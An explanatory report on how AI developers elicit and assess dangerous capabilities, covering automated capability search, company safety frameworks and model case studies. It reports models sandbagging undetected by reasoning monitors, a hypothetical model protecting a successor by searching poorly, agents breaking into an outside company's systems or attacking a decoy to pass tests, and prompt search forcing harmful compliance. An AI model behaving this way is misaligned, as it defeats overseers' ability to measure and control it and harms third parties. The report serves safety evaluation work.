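Elicitation usually begins with a named skill. The three researchers behind the ADAS scaffold search also built a system that looks for skills nobody has listed. In Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, one model acts as a scientist and invents tasks for the target. The search repeats four steps:

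1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task, with instructions and a scorer.
2. It revises the task, adjusting the difficulty to how well the target is doing.
3. A filter discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The target attempts the task several times, and the result joins the archive.

With GPT-4o as both scientist and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks showed that GPT-4o's abilities were uneven. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but got a three-step sum wrong. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not exhausted the scientist's ideas. A different scientist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 2,873 tasks for the same target, including many in areas that GPT-4o had not explored. Testers who rely on a single scientist model may therefore miss whole areas.

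Judging the answers was harder than inventing the tasks. In a survey, people considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Lu and colleagues report that the automatic scoring agreed well with people, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of correct answers that a scorer passes with the share of its passes that are correct. But people judged 78.6% of the answers correct, so a scorer that passed every answer would have reached 0.88.

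The automatic scoring passed about four in five of the answers that human raters marked wrong, and the raters marked more than half of the answers it failed as right. The raters may also have made mistakes, especially on difficult tasks, where agreement was lowest. Either way, the scores are too unreliable to support a claim about danger. The method is better suited to suggesting skills for experts to test properly, particularly since it does little to elicit the target's best performance beyond asking it to reason step by step.

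### Eliciting a behaviour is not measuring a capability

Another kind of agent searches for prompts that make a model behave in a chosen way. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator model trained to write a prompt that produces a given behaviour. The investigator first learns to predict which prompt led to a given reply, and is then rewarded for prompts that make the desired reply more likely. Later rounds of training penalise strategies it has already used, so that it finds several. Because the search happens mostly during training, the trained investigator can handle new requests without repeating it.

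The investigator agents got Llama 3.1 8B to comply with every harmful request in a subset of a standard collection, and to make false claims 85% of the time. These figures describe what the model can be led to write, but do not show whether its instructions for a dangerous task would work.

Sometimes a successful prompt reveals no skill. Li and colleagues found that, without the penalty for repetition, an investigator often told the target to repeat the desired words. Such a prompt isn't reasonable in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense, because it supplies the answer.

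When testers have no helpful-only model, investigator agents could still help with capability tests by finding prompts that the target does not refuse. The testers could then score the answers for correctness separately.

### Testing a model stronger than the agent

The agents in PostTrainBench were far more capable than the small models they trained. But when a developer tests its newest model for dangerous capabilities, that model may be more capable than any agent available to test it. A weaker agent can still run experiments and try published methods if an automatic scorer can detect success. It will struggle to write good demonstrations or to judge answers it could not have produced. The target may also learn to fool the agent, as happened to the weaker judges in Ryd and colleagues' experiments.

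Some evidence suggests that an agent can train a model closer to its own level. Chen and colleagues did not let their agents train a target on answers from the agent or any stronger model, so the gains did not come from copying a better model. In an early experiment, they also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version approached the released model's scores on the ten failures. This work covered well-defined behaviours with existing benchmarks, and the results may not apply to eliciting a skill that the agent lacks.

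Developers could avoid a difference in ability between tester and target by having the new model test itself, as GPT-4o did in the search for new tasks. But if the new model is sandbagging, it could deliberately underperform in both roles. An older model may be more trustworthy but less able to find what its successor can do.

An older model that wanted its successor released could deliberately search poorly for dangerous capabilities, and the result would look like an ordinary failure to find anything. Advanced models already contribute to developing their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Rank's team cites a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues in which models underperformed on machine learning experiments without the monitoring models noticing. None of the experiments described here tested whether an agent would search poorly to protect a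 successor.

Developers can check whether an agent is holding back by mixing positive controls among the models it tests, without telling it which are which. An agent that recognises the controls could pass while still holding back on the real target, so the controls need to resemble real targets. Using agents from several developers would provide a further check, although agents with similar training may share weaknesses.

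### What harmless benchmarks can show about hazardous ones

Much of the work in these experiments is the same whatever the subject of the training data. An agent that can find a crashed training run, shrink the dataset to fit the time left and repair a missing file can do the same when the data is about hacking. The chip time for one ten-hour run costs at most about $30, so attackers with a copy of an open model could also afford such agents. Success on harmless tasks is therefore good evidence that a lack of engineering skill won't stop attackers.

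The agents in PostTrainBench mostly trained on public datasets, which are plentiful for mathematics and programming but much scarcer for hazardous fields. *TrainExplorer* notes that its library may offer too little guidance in specialised areas with few published papers. An agent's score on school mathematics may therefore overstate how well it would do in virology. The score could also understate what someone with private data could achieve.

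The scoring method also limits the comparison. The agents came closest to the makers' versions, or beat them, on function calling, where a program can check every answer exactly. They remained furthest behind on creative writing, which a model has to judge. As with searches over prompts and scaffolds, this dependence on scoring favours cyber tests over biological ones.

Outside Anthropic's study, the target models were also smaller than leading models, with at most 4 billion weights. Training a leading model requires many chips and can fail in ways that don't arise on a single chip. The small models also started from very low scores, which left more easy gains than there would be in a model that had already been refined.

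Finally, an agent may refuse to do hazardous work, which a mathematics benchmark would not reveal. An agent asked to improve a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens might decline or make only a token effort, and testers could mistake the low result for the target model's limit. Developers can use a helpful-only version of their own agent. Outside testers need the developer to give them one, and must then secure two dangerous models, the agent and the target.

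## How developers and regulators use the results

Leading AI companies publish policies that set capability thresholds and state what the company will do when a model reaches one. With each new model, they usually also publish a system card, a report on how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. The policies show how much elicitation a developer has promised, while the cards show how much it reports having done and how it used the scores to reach a decision.

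### What the policies ask of testers

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says its testers try to approximate what people who might misuse a model could get out of it. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and "the best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testing should include fine-tuning. The company regards the result of any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

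Google DeepMind makes less detailed commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. Its testers aim to equip a model with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", so that they test the kind of system people will probably build around it. The company relies more on a buffer, setting an alert level below the capability it is worried about. It says it may test more often or change the alert level if progress speeds up.

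Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, it tested models without the training that makes them refuse, and allowed for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports, according to *Section 2*, a published summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. One misleading score therefore has less effect on the conclusion, but outsiders also have less to check, because an overall judgement can rely partly on a weak test without breaking any particular rule.

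Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation that will "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and that matches the means of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. This wording is the most demanding of the four, though people could disagree widely about what counts as "state of the art".

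California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Because developers can be fined for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks, they have a reason to keep those commitments vague.

A developer could satisfy all of this wording without ever measuring how often its methods find a capability that it knows is there.

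### Two audits

The same audit, published in December 2025, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company justifies its elicitation as thorough enough for the attackers it expects. On that criterion, OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. The top scores were high for this audit, in which the best overall score was 34% and the median was 18%.

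Promises to test again were rarer. Anthropic scored 100% for naming both a time interval and an amount of extra computing that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Seven companies also scored 10% or less on a separate criterion, whether they allow for later improvements in fine-tuning and scaffolds. Microsoft scored 50% on that criterion for promising to retest at least every six months.

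Good elicitation affects a release only if the company acts on the result. No company scored above 50% on whether it would stop development when its safeguards fell short. None promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

The auditors scored documents, so the scores reflect what a company wrote about its testing rather than how well it tested. They also gave more weight to whether a commitment was present than to how good it was. Anthropic's scores apply to the policy that version 3 replaced.

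*Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, covers published academic studies instead of companies' own reports. The auditors identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, out of 112,303 candidates. They used an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI to measure how far the tested models were behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

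That figure is probably too high. Most papers do not say when testing took place, so the auditors had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

The findings on test conditions depend less on such estimates. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and just over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A regulator who reads that AI cannot do some hazardous task may be reading about an old, cheap model with reasoning turned off. The audit did not repeat any of the experiments, so it does not show how many conclusions would change.

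### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and it began the release two days later.

A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

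OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. But the flaws were public, and Astra might have seen them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two new flaws.

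The most demanding tests had no known answer. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 assistant agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra compromised the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to compromise the browser, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release after another 12 hours.

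This design suits a threshold for attacks carried out without human help. It probably understates what a skilled criminal could do with the model, because such a person would steer it away from dead ends.

Independent results were a little less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, so they offer little reassurance. Still, OpenAI's own tests showed success against two well-protected products, and its threshold refers to "many", so the company read its own definition fairly cautiously.

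OpenAI says it tried a variety of elicitation methods, including prompts and scaffolds, and calls the scores "a lower bound on potential capabilities". It does not say how many methods it tried or how much they raised the scores. This omission mattered little for the cyber decision, because a success counts however the testers obtained it.

The classification delayed and narrowed the release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and at first offered the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It also paused some training for two weeks, but that pause followed a security incident rather than a test score.

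In biology, the decision depended much more on how OpenAI handled refusals. OpenAI ran four tests for its High level and scored each one twice, counting every refusal as a success the second time.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score as measured | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
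| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Adjusting for 16 refusals or partial answers among the 60 questions moved Astra's score on the hands-on test from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, since a better scaffold might also correct some wrong answers. With three tests above the threshold, OpenAI treated Astra as High.

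To reach Critical in biology, a model must be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI ran four tests on Astra, three of them new, that used safer substitutes for that work. It also ran the three new tests on a helpful-only model. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four, but OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says most were difficult to set.

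An older test that OpenAI was retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that exactly one would. Astra scored 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, although picking one at random would presumably be right about a fifth of the time. A score as low as Astra's probably reflects how the model approached the question more than its knowledge of biology.

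OpenAI also asked Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly. It found no sign that Astra sandbagged unprompted in the biology tests, but the absence of such signs in a model's reasoning is now weak evidence that the model tried its best.

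### Claude Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and judged that the model had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the next threshold, for help with novel ones. The first judgement can be based on what the model did in testing, but the second requires some reason to think that better elicitation would not have brought the model to the higher threshold.

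Anthropic has treated doubt as enough reason to add safeguards at a lower capability threshold. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, along with probing by experts, long virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help to require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. Poor elicitation does less harm under such a rule, because testers who are unsure still add the safeguards. They leave out safeguards the model needs only if poor elicitation makes them confident that it doesn't need them.

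This rule is harder to apply at every level. If a developer had to treat each new model as capable of helping with novel weapons until proven otherwise, it might never release one, because no search can establish a model's maximum capability. Developers therefore tend to look for positive reasons to think the model falls short of this higher threshold.

One such reason is that a stronger model also fell short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its assessment by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This comparison saves a great deal of testing, but, as with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, any capability that testers missed in the earlier model would go unnoticed in the new one too.

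A model that is better overall can still be worse at the skill that matters. In SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI describes in GPT-6 Astra's card, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on one virology test but scored 6 points lower on another biology test than GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model overall. A developer's most capable model also has no stronger predecessor to compare it with.

Events outside the capability tests sometimes change the assessment. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's assessment, though.

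### Margins and retesting in practice

OpenAI provided a rare measurement of how large a safety margin might need to be in November 2026, when it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training in security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark of attacks on known flaws. Astra had scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. Further training therefore added about 6 points, or 14% of the original score, within roughly two months of Astra's release. Some of the gain may reflect fewer refusals, though OpenAI says the new model also did better on most tasks that Astra had attempted.

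Astra was already classified as Critical in cybersecurity, so the gain did not change its classification. A similar gain could matter for a model near a threshold. On the biology test where Astra came closest to the Critical threshold, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. A 14% increase would bring that score to 0.602, just over the threshold, though there is no particular reason to expect the same gain in biology.

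Predictions about future models have been even less reliable. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI described even these results as minimum capabilities. A developer that had scheduled its testing around AISI's prediction would have been unprepared for these results.

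OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, keeps the new Astra model at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public at High in AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Astra's scores on the tests for High in biology fell slightly. Outside testers disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats.

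Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. That is possible, especially given what OpenAI found when it told the earlier Astra to sandbag. But different prompts, refusals and noise could also produce this pattern, and nobody has separated these possible causes. Testers could start by running Sequitur's elicitation method on OpenAI's questions and OpenAI's method on Sequitur's questions. If the scores depended on the method, the disagreement would mostly come from how the model was tested.

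### What better detection is worth

A hypothetical example shows how automated search changes a developer's decisions. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. Ordinary testing detects 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Automated search raises detection to 85% but also raises false alarms to 8%, because it sometimes finds harmless outputs that the scorer mistakes for dangerous ones. The developer holds back every model that the tests flag and clears the rest.

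| Out of 1,000 models | Ordinary testing | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and held back | 120 | 170 |
| Dangerous but cleared | 80 | 30 |
| Harmless but held back | 16 | 64 |
| Harmless and cleared | 784 | 736 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 9.3% | 3.9% |

If p is the share of models that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the last row is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

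The search catches an additional 50 dangerous models and needlessly delays an additional 48 harmless ones. It is therefore worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is at least about as bad as needlessly delaying a harmless one. Hardly anyone would dispute that for a serious weapons risk.

When dangerous models are rarer, the search delays more harmless models for each additional dangerous one it catches. If only one model in 50 is dangerous, the search catches 5 more dangerous models in every 1,000 and delays about 59 more harmless ones, or roughly 12 delays for each catch. A developer might still accept that ratio for a catastrophic risk, but would want to reduce false alarms.

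The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to read the transcripts of successful attempts. If this brought the false alarm rate back to 2% without lowering detection, the main benefit would be that 48 fewer harmless models were wrongly flagged. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous would fall only from 3.9% to 3.7%.

Nearly all of the safety gain comes from the detection rate. If the search had raised detection only to 65%, with the same 8% of false alarms, a cleared model would still be dangerous 8.7% of the time. The developer would have caught 10 more dangerous models but caused 48 needless delays. Kaur found that developers almost never publish the detection rate, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases applies.

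### When better methods seem to move the threshold

Critics can object that improving elicitation in effect tightens the rules, because a model that would have passed last year fails this year although neither the model nor the written threshold has changed. Results also become harder to compare over time. For Astra's card, OpenAI retired several saturated tests, changed how it scored ExploitBench and replaced part of another benchmark's scoring program.

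The reply is that the thresholds describe what a model enables people to do, so if a better method shows that last year's model had already crossed one, last year's measurement was wrong. This is convincing if attackers could also use the method, but less so if the laboratory needed resources that no attacker has.

When scores from old and new methods aren't comparable, developers can run both methods on the same older model and report both scores. They can also report scores at several settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 by publishing a curve across levels of reasoning effort.

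The December 2025 audit found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly justifying the change. A developer under commercial pressure could respond to better elicitation by rewriting the threshold so that its model stays below it. Publishing each change and the reason for it would at least make this visible.

### The cost of full-strength testing

Computing is often a small part of an evaluation's cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy cost $168, so 12 runs cost about $2,000, but building the network took five months. Expert time is also scarce, and outside testers usually get little of it. AISI could not finish testing whether Astra, acting as an agent, could evade monitoring, partly because it had limited time before release.

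Developers could save effort by screening models with quick tests and keeping the full search for those that come near a threshold. In the invented example, suppose screening sends 95% of the dangerous models and 40% of the harmless ones to the full search. Testers would then run the full search on 510 models instead of 1,000. If the errors of the two stages are independent, testers would miss about 38 dangerous models instead of 30.

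Whether this screening is worthwhile depends on which models it wrongly clears. A quick test uses weak elicitation, so it will tend to miss models whose abilities are hard to bring out, and those are the models the full search is meant to catch. A low threshold for moving on to the full search reduces this problem but saves less, because more models get the full search.

### When testing causes harm

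In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with the test. The Insider reports that the agents were looking for answers to their assigned task. Anthropic also disclosed incidents from its own cyber evaluations. An elicitation search is especially prone to this kind of failure because the model refuses less, has more tools, and gets thousands of attempts, and the search rewards whatever succeeds.

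OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It isolated its systems more strictly, restricted network access, expanded monitoring, and delayed one large training run until 28 August. After further incidents, it paused training again in late September. According to The Insider, it resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet. The version of ExploitGym used for Astra also runs offline and does not let the model install extra software.

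These limits make the test safer and probably lower the score. A real attacker has internet access and can install any useful software. Testers can recover some of the loss by putting copies of reference material and common tools inside the closed network. They could also test a model on harmless tasks with and without internet access, and use the difference as part of their safety margin.

Developers can also make a model less inclined to break out while leaving its abilities intact. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking a decoy outside its assignment. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs. Astra never tried it and still solved some of the tasks without cheating.

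GPT-6 Cyber left the decoy alone in 99.93% of runs when it had no additional safety instructions. At that rate, a search that made 10,000 attempts under similar conditions would produce about seven violations on average. OpenAI is also worried that models may recognise such tests and behave better than they would elsewhere. Developers therefore still need a closed network, with the model's good behaviour as an added safeguard.

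Testing also creates a theft risk, because a helpful-only version of a Critical model, or one fine-tuned for hacking, would be more useful to a criminal than the public version. OpenAI has encrypted its stored copies of Astra and restricted access to them. In biology, the company limits the hazard by testing on substitutes, such as data from viruses that infect only bacteria, though this makes the scores harder to relate to real threats.

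If developers skipped the tests, users would discover the capability first, under weaker monitoring and perhaps with worse intentions. But testers do not always need to finish a search. Once Astra had compromised a protected browser and an operating system, OpenAI had the evidence it needed for its highest cyber classification. Searching further for the model's maximum capability would have added risk, and been worthwhile only if the result could change the safeguards.
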